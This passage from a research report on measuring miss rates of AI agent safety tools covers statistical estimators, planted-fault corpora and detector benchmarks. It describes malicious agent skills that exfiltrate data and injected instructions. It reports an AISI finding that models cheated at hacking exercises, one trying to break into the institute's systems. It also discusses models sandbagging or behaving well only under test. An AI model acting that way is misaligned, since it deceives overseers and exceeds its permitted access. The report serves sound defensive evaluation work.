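Etteib and colleagues could supply the counts for this formula because people had checked the alarms. Most comparisons of scanners on public hubs have only unchecked alarms.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the hub Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%).

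| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 6,032 |
| Exactly two | 1,629 |
| Exactly three | 540 |
| Exactly four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

If every alarm were correct, so little agreement would suggest that many more malicious skills had escaped all five scanners. For k tools, ecologists can use a formula by Anne Chao, in which f₁ is the number of faults that exactly one tool found and f₂ the number that exactly two found:

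estimated total = faults found + (k − 1)/k × f₁² / (2f₂)

For these scanners, the formula gives about 17,300 malicious skills, or 64% of all the skills tested. That estimate is implausibly high, probably because of false alarms. Each scanner has its own false alarms, which increase f₁ much more than f₂.

A hypothetical hub of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, shows how large this error can be. Two scanners each catch half of the malicious skills and wrongly flag 5% of the benign ones, independently of each other. Each scanner flags 545 skills. Both flag 25 of the same malicious skills and, by chance, about 25 of the same benign ones. The two-tool formula gives 545 × 545 / 50, or about 5,900 malicious skills. If a reviewer first removed the false alarms, the formula would give 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is correct. If the scanners used similar rules and wrongly flagged the same benign skills,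 the estimate from raw alarms would be about 570.

Holzbauer and colleagues also examined how many alarms were likely to be correct. They randomly sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and used a model to compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people then reviewed 18 of the projects and judged all of them benign.

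This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of skills that are malicious. The model read only part of each project, and an attacker could make a project look respectable. A review of 18 projects found no malicious ones, but that result is compatible with a true share of up to 15%. Holzbauer and colleagues treat scanner results as warnings that need interpretation, not as labels.

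Using only the 33 skills flagged by all five scanners as the answer key would give every scanner perfect recall, just as Snyk's answer key did for Snyk Code. Those skills may still be a sensible place for reviewers to start.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Good–Turing estimation needs only one tool, provided that the tool can find the same fault more than once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers, as Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, recount. If a tool makes n finds and f₁ faults appear exactly once among them, then:

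chance that the next find is a new fault ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a red-team tool carries out 200 successful attacks on an agent, and somebody sorts them by the weakness they exploited. If ten weaknesses appear only once, the next successful attack has about a 5% chance of revealing a new weakness.

Dividing the number of faults found exactly once by the total number of finds, n, estimates the chance that the next find is a new fault. A fault that accounts for a share p of finds appears exactly once among n finds with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average. The chance that the fault is absent from the first n finds and then turns up in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost the same for a rare fault. Over all faults, these differences add up to at most 1/n, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

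A single estimate can be off by much more. Bubeck and colleagues give a margin of error that holds however common or rare the faults are. At 95% confidence, it is about 36 percentage points for 200 finds and 5 points for 10,000. The true chance in the example could therefore be as high as 41%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same weakness. It will be close to 100% if every new wording of an attack counts separately, because almost all the weaknesses will then appear only once, and close to zero if all the wordings count as one. The estimate doesn't give a miss rate either, because a 5% chance of finding something new could come from one undiscovered weakness or from a thousand very rare ones.

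### Residual risk in fuzzing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing. Each generated input is treated as an animal an ecologist has caught, and its path through the program as the animal's species. An input that crashes the program counts as a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing. If no crash has occurred yet, the first one will therefore be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species.

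Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and found no crashes.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 1.6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 15 minutes |

These figures help a tester decide when to stop. AFL's own display was less useful because it showed only the time since the last new path. This was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become much rarer by then.

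After AFL had run for 12 hours, Chao's formula, applied to inputs instead of tools, gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was about 18% too high.

All of this applies only to inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and a long run without new paths does not show that this code is safe. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers who have no better fuzzer and no more resources than the tester.

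The estimate can also be far too high, because most newly reached code contains no bug and one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested it on four programs with bugs that fuzzers could find. Its average error ranged from 124 to 3,557 times the actual chance of finding a bug.

In Lee and Böhme's example, after 99 inputs, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one input. The hundredth input enters an unexplored part of the program and raises this number to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece of code, which gives three inputs and an estimate of 3%. In the test with real bugs, this correction reduced the error to between 38 and 348 times the actual chance.

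Good–Turing assumes that the chance of finding a particular error stays the same, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) note in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this chance rises when a fuzzer learns from earlier inputs. On eight programs, Lee and Böhme found that one estimator designed for such fuzzers put the chance of reaching new code at least 100 times too low. A tester who relied on it would stop much too early. Red-team tools that adapt their attacks to the agent's replies also break Good–Turing's assumption, so the same underestimate could occur there.

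A rough estimate may still be good enough to direct a search. Bubeck and colleagues propose a method for choosing among search tools. At each step, it estimates each tool's chance of finding something new, adds a bonus for tools it has seldom used, and runs the tool with the highest total. The method only needs to rank the tools correctly, so an error that affects all of them equally does little harm.

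### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

A fuzzer's inputs may be nothing like those of real users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the Good–Turing formula to reports from users who test software before its release. If s defects appear in exactly one of n reports, the paper uses s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an unreported defect.

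The formula gives more weight to defects that affect more people. One undiscovered defect on a sign-in page can matter more than ten in an obscure menu, and a count of remaining defects would hide the difference. The formula needs a record of every time a user encounters a defect, so a normal bug list won't work because it merges repeated reports into one entry.

The bound holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested it only on simulated software, with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true chance in 47% of individual simulations, so a developer with one set of reports could well have gotten a figure that was too low.

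Fixing defects can also make the estimate out of date. If a common defect stops users from reaching part of a program, fixing it may expose other defects that no earlier report could have included. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas present the estimate as a snapshot of the current version and say developers should recalculate it as new reports arrive.

User reports could also entirely miss hidden attacks on AI agents, like those in Gray Swan's later contest, even if the attacks affected many users.

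### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests will probably pass a test of 1,000, but it is almost certain to give at least one such answer among a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures. For each test question, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers to the question or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce a specific harmful answer. Even if the model refuses a question almost every time, p can still be slightly above zero.

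The questions with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues take the top ten in the test set, convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line:

score of the riskiest of n questions ≈ c + d × log n

Here c and d are fitted constants. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods.

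For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

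This is the most direct evidence that testers can estimate failures they have not yet seen, but the tester has to name the behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. The forecast does not cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. If the model behaves better in tests than in use, the forecast would be too low.

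## How could comparable ground truth for agent safety be built?

Estimates made without a list of faults can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a fair comparison of safety tools still needs a corpus of known faults. Most of the steps needed to build one already exist in software testing or agent research, but nobody seems to have combined them.

For example, an evaluator could plant a fault in a skill that an agent uses to pay suppliers' invoices. Whenever an invoice is in a foreign currency, the skill would upload the company's supplier list to an outside server, supposedly to check the exchange rate. LAVA's five requirements for planted bugs apply fairly directly to such a fault.

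| LAVA's requirement | For an agent | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and plentiful | a program generates and checks the faults | evaluators reuse one corpus until developers have tuned their tools to it |
| Spread through the run | some faults appear at once, others after hours or in a later session | a tool that examines only the start of a run scores well |
| Embedded in realistic code | the upload happens in the middle of ordinary bookkeeping | a tool can recognise the staged setting |
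| Comes with a triggering input | a recorded run shows the supplier list leaving the company | a correct verdict of "safe" may count as a miss |
| Rarely triggered | only foreign-currency invoices cause the upload | a few routine tests find every fault |

Faults planted in agents need more common triggers than those in LAVA's main corpus, which matched one value in 4.3 billion, because no tool can run billions of conversations. If a fault appears only on foreign-currency invoices, and one invoice in 500 is in a foreign currency, a tool that tries 100 random invoices will miss the fault 82% of the time. That makes the fault hard to find but not impossible. A corpus could include faults that appear in anything from one task in ten to one in a thousand, with separate results for each level. A trigger's rarity hardly affects a scanner that only reads the skill's files.

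### Recording the harm

*MalSkillBench* comes closest to meeting the requirement for a recorded harmful run. A language model without safety refusals wrote attacks into skills modelled on ordinary ones. A coding agent then used each skill in a sealed environment while other programs logged files, processes and network connections. If the attack failed, the model received the reason and could retry up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two reviewers examined 300 of these and agreed with every label.

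This process would need some changes before it could supply faults for every kind of tool. Each run lasted at most six minutes, so an attack that needed longer could not pass. A skill with injected instructions also passed if the agent noticed them and refused to obey. A scanner should still catch such a skill, because it is malicious. But a red-team tool that attacked the agent through this skill and reported no weakness would be right, and scoring it against the corpus would wrongly count that as a miss.

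The evaluator should also publish how many candidate attacks failed. In one category, where attacks were hidden in comments, invisible characters or similar places, 62.5% passed, compared with 89.7% of those in which the whole skill was a disguise. Removing failed attacks keeps the labels correct, but the remaining attacks may be less subtle than those a patient attacker would use.

### Fault classes and harmless twins

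Evaluators can't count misses until they agree on what a tool should find. *MalSkillBench* covers only deliberate attacks and sorts them by 15 kinds of behaviour, by whether the attack is in code, text or both, and by how it was inserted, which gives 108 combinations. *MaliciousSkillBench* records intent, origin and evidence separately, and does not relabel a skill as malicious if its source labelled it only vulnerable or suspicious.

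A general corpus could classify each fault by harm and by intent. The harm might be leaked data, lost money, deleted files or a disabled safeguard. The fault might be intended by the skill's author, intended by an outsider who hid instructions in something the agent read, or accidental. If a programmer had left the supplier upload in by accident, the harm would be the same, but a scanner built to find malicious authors could reasonably not flag it. Separate scores for each class would keep this difference in definitions from being mistaken for a difference in detection ability. Yadav also recommends publishing which classes a test suite covers, so that users can see its gaps before they rely on the score.

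Each faulty item also needs a harmless twin that looks as similar as possible. Here the twin would upload the same supplier list, but to the company's own audit server and with the user's agreement. A tool that flags every upload would catch the fault but also wrongly flag the twin. In software, Zitser's patched programs and Juliet's flawless code served as the harmless twins.

The choice of harmless items can greatly change the results. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read an agent's tool calls and decide whether the agent has been hijacked. One simple detector caught 77% of the attacks in AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, 12% of its alarms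 would be correct when the rest were ordinary runs, but only 4% when the rest were hard negatives.

Twins also solve a labelling problem, because an evaluator who writes a twin knows what it does. *MaliciousSkillBench* began with 48,217 supposedly benign skills but found good enough evidence for only 2,251 of them, because the lack of a flag from a scanner or marketplace is weak evidence that a skill is safe. The generator behind *MalSkillBench* already starts from an ordinary skill, which could serve as a basic twin with almost no extra work, but its published tests instead used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

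### Running trivial detectors first

Planting faults can leave traces that reveal them, as LAVA's constants did. The evaluator should therefore first test whether simple detectors can find the planted faults from surface features alone, such as word counts, text length or fixed phrases.

Abbasi and colleagues found that a classifier based on word frequencies ranked a random attacked run in AgentDrift above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. One of its strongest clues was the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but only 5% of attacked ones. Removing digits barely reduced the score, because traces of the generator's templates were spread over many words. In AgentDojo, a search for five fixed attack phrases did almost as well, at 99.8%. But a word-frequency classifier trained on AgentDrift scored 52% on AgentDojo, about the same as chance.

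Twins make this check easy to run. The evaluator trains the trivial detector on some of the pairs, then tests whether it can pick out the faulty item in each of the others. A detector that guesses at random will be right on 59 or more of 100 pairs less than 5% of the time. If the trivial detector scores that high, the evaluator should find out which clue it used.

When a trivial detector catches a planted fault, the evaluator should discard the fault only if the clue comes from the planting method and has nothing to do with the harm. The evaluator should then repair the generator so that it stops leaving that clue. Faults with easy clues that real attackers also leave, such as a command to download and run an unknown program, should stay in the corpus, because removing them would make every tool look worse than it is.

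### Several planting methods

Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in AuditBench's models in different ways, and the method strongly affected which auditors succeeded. How an attack is planted also affects whether scanners catch it. In *MalSkillBench*, the rules in Cisco's skill-scanner caught 77% of generated attacks in which the skill's text had the agent download a file for a script to run. For each of three methods of hiding an attack in the text, they caught less than 21%.

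Corpus builders should therefore create cases with several methods, including different generating models and some human authors, and report results for each method. Bundt and colleagues similarly recommended widening the range of software bugs to include more complex triggers and locations far from commonly used code.

### Natural faults and who labels them

Ground truth needs faults found in the wild as well as planted ones. *MalSkillBench* searched public reports of malicious skills, looked for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted versions from repository histories. Two security researchers reviewed each skill and resolved any disagreement about its label through discussion.

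The result was 703 natural malicious skills, but 569 of them (81%) came from two accounts. A scanner that recognises those two authors' habits would score very well. The evaluator should limit how many skills one author can contribute, or count each campaign once.

A set of natural faults is also biased, because somebody had to find each one. As Bundt and colleagues point out, a test on known bugs may favour tools that resemble whatever found those bugs. One remedy is to have people review a random sample of items without seeing any tool's verdict, though the sample would need to be large if faults are rare.

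Agents' own misbehaviour may be easier to collect. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat at hacking exercises. When a configuration error made one exercise impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Setting deliberately impossible tasks might therefore be an easy way to collect natural faults, though it would mostly produce cheating.

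At least two people should label each run independently, and the evaluator should publish how often their labels differed before they discussed them. The agents cannot label these runs themselves, because when AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Running the comparison

Once the corpus exists, tools can still gain an unfair advantage from how the evaluator runs the test.

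Holding out whole sources prevents a scanner from scoring well because it has learned one collection's style. Abbasi and colleagues found that two detectors can swap places in a ranking when the agent's tools are unfamiliar. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls had a 93.6% chance of ranking an attack above a harmless run when it knew all the tool names, compared with 87.9% for a simpler detector. With every name hidden, the network scored 67.4% and the simpler detector 78.7%. Items used for development should also stay out of the final score. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their auditing tools on 12 of AuditBench's 56 models, and their published averages include those 12.

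Fresh private batches, like those Leek planned for software bugs, keep developers from tuning a tool to the test. The evaluator could run each tool on a private batch, publish the batch after scoring and generate another. Batches will differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should run one unchanged reference tool on all of them. If the reference tool's miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, the new batch is probably harder. Many scanners send text to an outside company's language model, so a batch may stop being private after its first use.

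The evaluator should fix each tool's operating point before the test so that a developer can't choose whichever threshold looks best afterwards. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds on training data and found that they did not always carry over. The simple detector's false-positive rate was between 12% and 32% on familiar kinds of work and between 50% and 72% on unfamiliar ones. The evaluator also has to keep the underlying model fixed. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request, on AgentDojo with two different models. It missed 10.0% of hijacked runs and flagged 17.3% of harmless ones with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 11.7% and 3.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

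Running a tool repeatedly on the same faults separates those it always misses from those it misses by chance, but it does not replace testing on new faults. Ten runs on 20 faults produce 200 verdicts but still give evidence about only 20 faults.

Finally, the evaluator should record whether the tool reached each fault, triggered it, recognised it and acted on it, to show at which step any miss occurred. In the invoice example, the evaluator can log which files the tool read, whether a dummy server received the supplier list, whether the tool's notes mention the upload, and what verdict the tool gave. The logging should happen outside the agent's environment, where the tool cannot detect it.

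| | Planted | Reached | Triggered | Recognised | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 200 | 190 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Tool B | 200 | 190 | 170 | 100 | 86 |

Both tools miss 57% of the faults. Tool A needs better attacks, while tool B needs a better judge.

### How many faults are enough?

A tool that catches every planted fault may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is m, it catches all of n independent faults with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 5%, this probability is 5.1% for 58 faults and 4.8% for 59. A test with no misses therefore needs at least 59 faults to support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

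The table shows how many faults the evaluator needs if the tool misses none, one or two.

| Miss rate to rule out | None missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply only to the kind of fault tested. A test with 59 disguised uploads doesn't measure how often a scanner misses unauthorised payments, so an evaluator who wants the same assurance for ten classes of fault needs 590 in total.

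The faults also have to be independent. If the 59 faults came from ten templates, and a tool always caught either all or none of the faults from a template, the evaluator would have only ten independent results. Catching every fault would then rule out only miss rates above 26%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on harmless twins. Testing 59 twins without a false alarm supports a false-positive rate below 5%, but a 5% rate on a hub with 60,000 skills would mean 3,000 false alarms. To support a rate below 0.1%, the evaluator would need to test about 3,000 harmless items, also without a false alarm.

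Evaluators can compare two tools using fewer faults if they test both on the same ones. Suppose tool A misses 10 of 100 faults and tool B misses 20. If A's ten misses are all among B's 20, then A caught ten faults that B missed, and B caught none that A missed. If the tools were equally good, a split of ten to none would occur only 0.2% of the time. If the tools have no misses in common, the split is 20 to 10, and a difference at least that large would occur about 10% of the time. The miss rates are the same in both cases, so evaluators should publish each tool's verdict on every fault, not just the totals.

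### Combining planted and natural faults

Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool misses 20 of 200 planted faults (10%) and 20 of 50 natural ones (40%). Pooling them gives 40 misses out of 250, or 16%. That would be the right answer only if one fifth of the faults that users meet resembled the natural ones, because one fifth of the corpus is natural. In general:

miss rate in use = w × natural miss rate + (1 − w) × planted miss rate

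Here w is the share of faults in use that resemble the natural set. If w is 0.8, the miss rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, more than double the pooled figure.

The 34% has a 95% margin of about 11 percentage points either way, nearly all of it due to the small number of natural faults. Another 1,000 planted faults would barely narrow the margin, but another 50 natural ones would cut it to about 8 points. Nobody knows w exactly either, so an evaluator should publish the two miss rates separately and let readers try different values of w.

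### Do planted faults predict natural ones?

An evaluator can test this by scoring the same tools on both sets and comparing the rankings. *MalSkillBench* publishes enough counts to do this for five scanner configurations. The planted set here includes 27 samples from toolmakers' own tests, and the results for Sentry's scanner are given as ranges because the published figures are incomplete.

| Scanner | Missed, of 3,241 planted | Missed, of 703 natural |
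|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner, full mode | about 1% or less | 4% to 8% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with model | 8% | 2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 11% | 26% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 82% | 23% |
| VirusTotal | 93% | 12% |

Six of the ten possible pairs of scanners are in the same order in both columns, compared with an average of five for random rankings. Sentry's and Cisco's scanners take the top two places in both columns, but the order of the other three is reversed. *MalSkillBench* describes its rankings on natural skills and on the full benchmark as almost opposite, which is too strong for these five scanners.

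The paper attributes the change to the narrow mix of natural attacks, 87% of which deliver malware. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, caught 99% of those. But the mix cannot fully explain the change, because the paper's figures imply that VirusTotal caught at most about a tenth of the planted attacks that deliver malware. It probably matched the natural attacks to files and downloads from known campaigns, and the planted attacks contained no known material. So even within one fault class, the miss rate on planted attacks could be a very poor guide to the miss rate on natural ones.

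A better test would use more tools and draw its natural faults from many authors. Two random rankings of three tools agree perfectly one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five tools. At least some tools must also be able to find some of the natural faults, because a set in which no tool finds anything, like Bundt and colleagues' natural bugs, gives no ranking. Testing successive versions of each tool would also help show whether a version that catches more planted faults catches more natural ones.

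If the rankings agree but the miss rates differ, planted faults can help a buyer choose between tools but cannot show how much a tool misses in use. If the rankings disagree too, planted faults still help find a tool's weak points, as they did for AFLFast, but the evaluator should not publish a ranking based on them.

### Publishing or keeping the faults secret

A public corpus lets developers train their tools on the answers, as Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues expected, and it might also help attackers. *MalSkillBench* released its malicious skills and code, including a method for rewriting an attack until it works. The added risk is probably modest, because the attacks are built from 3,026 known malicious software packages and 20,961 prompts from public collections, but the method saves an attacker some effort.

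Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outsiders cannot correct labels they cannot check. MalWild's labels and DARPA's count of its own planted bugs both needed correcting. *MaliciousSkillBench* had to get 236 skills from the original researchers before testing anything on them, because two of its collections had published labels without the skills.

Temporary secrecy seems the best compromise. Before the test, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the batch and its labels, so that any later change would be detectable. The evaluator would then release everything after scoring. Abbasi and colleagues used such a fingerprint to register their plan before they ran AlignmentCheck. A few outside reviewers could check the labels before release under a confidentiality agreement. Some batches might be too dangerous to release even after scoring, and readers would have to rely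 on those reviewers.

Releasing old batches also reveals how the generator works, so the evaluator has to keep changing the planting methods as well.

### Failures that are hard to plant

Some dangers do not fit this design well. For example, an agent might gradually start to behave unsafely over weeks of work, and recording thousands of such runs would be slow and expensive. An evaluator could instead start the agent from a saved state with weeks of history in its memory. This would test whether a tool detects the problem, but not whether the tool would have run the agent long enough to cause it.

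Evaluators can plant some faults in groups of agents, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh did by removing restrictions from workflows. Planting a fault is harder when every part is harmless alone. *MaliciousSkillBench* cites research on skills that do harm only in combination and can get past scanners that inspect one skill at a time. A corpus would have to treat each such combination as a single fault and pair it with a closely matched harmless combination.

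The hardest case is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because the evaluator needs a recorded harmful run and the model won't produce one during a test. Researchers can substitute a model that misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password, as in the auditing game on deliberate underperformance. AISI warns that this may not represent how real underperformance would emerge. Real underperformance might be easier or harder to catch, so evaluators should list failures that a model hides during tests as "not measured" instead of leaving them out of the results.

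### Proposals from standards bodies

A limited search found no 2026 proposal from a standards body or AI safety institute to use planted faults to measure the miss rates of agent safety tools. Several proposals cover parts of this work.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice agreed by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, calculating whether a test has enough items, and keeping questions or answers private. All three would improve a fault corpus. But the document does not explain how to build a new evaluation, and it excludes red-team tests, tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although it notes that much of its advice also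 applies to agents.

The US draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a wider scope. NIST issued this voluntary guidance for comment in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered research on how reliably agents perform, which is relevant to the need for repeated runs.

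NIST used results from 22 AI models to show that generalised linear mixed models, a type of statistical model, can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Applied to a fault corpus, such a model could separate the variation between faults from the variation between runs. To address cheating, NIST also advises evaluators to review the records of runs, close loopholes in tasks and standardise what agents may do. Two red-team tools are hard to compare if only one of them attacks an agent that has internet access.

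NIST's current projects include an AI Agent Standards Initiative and research on evaluating agents, and it expects to publish guidelines for further types of evaluation (NIST, 2026). NIST could use those guidelines to ask anyone who publishes a safety tool's results to state the tool's miss rate, its false-positive rate at the same threshold, and the faults used to measure them.
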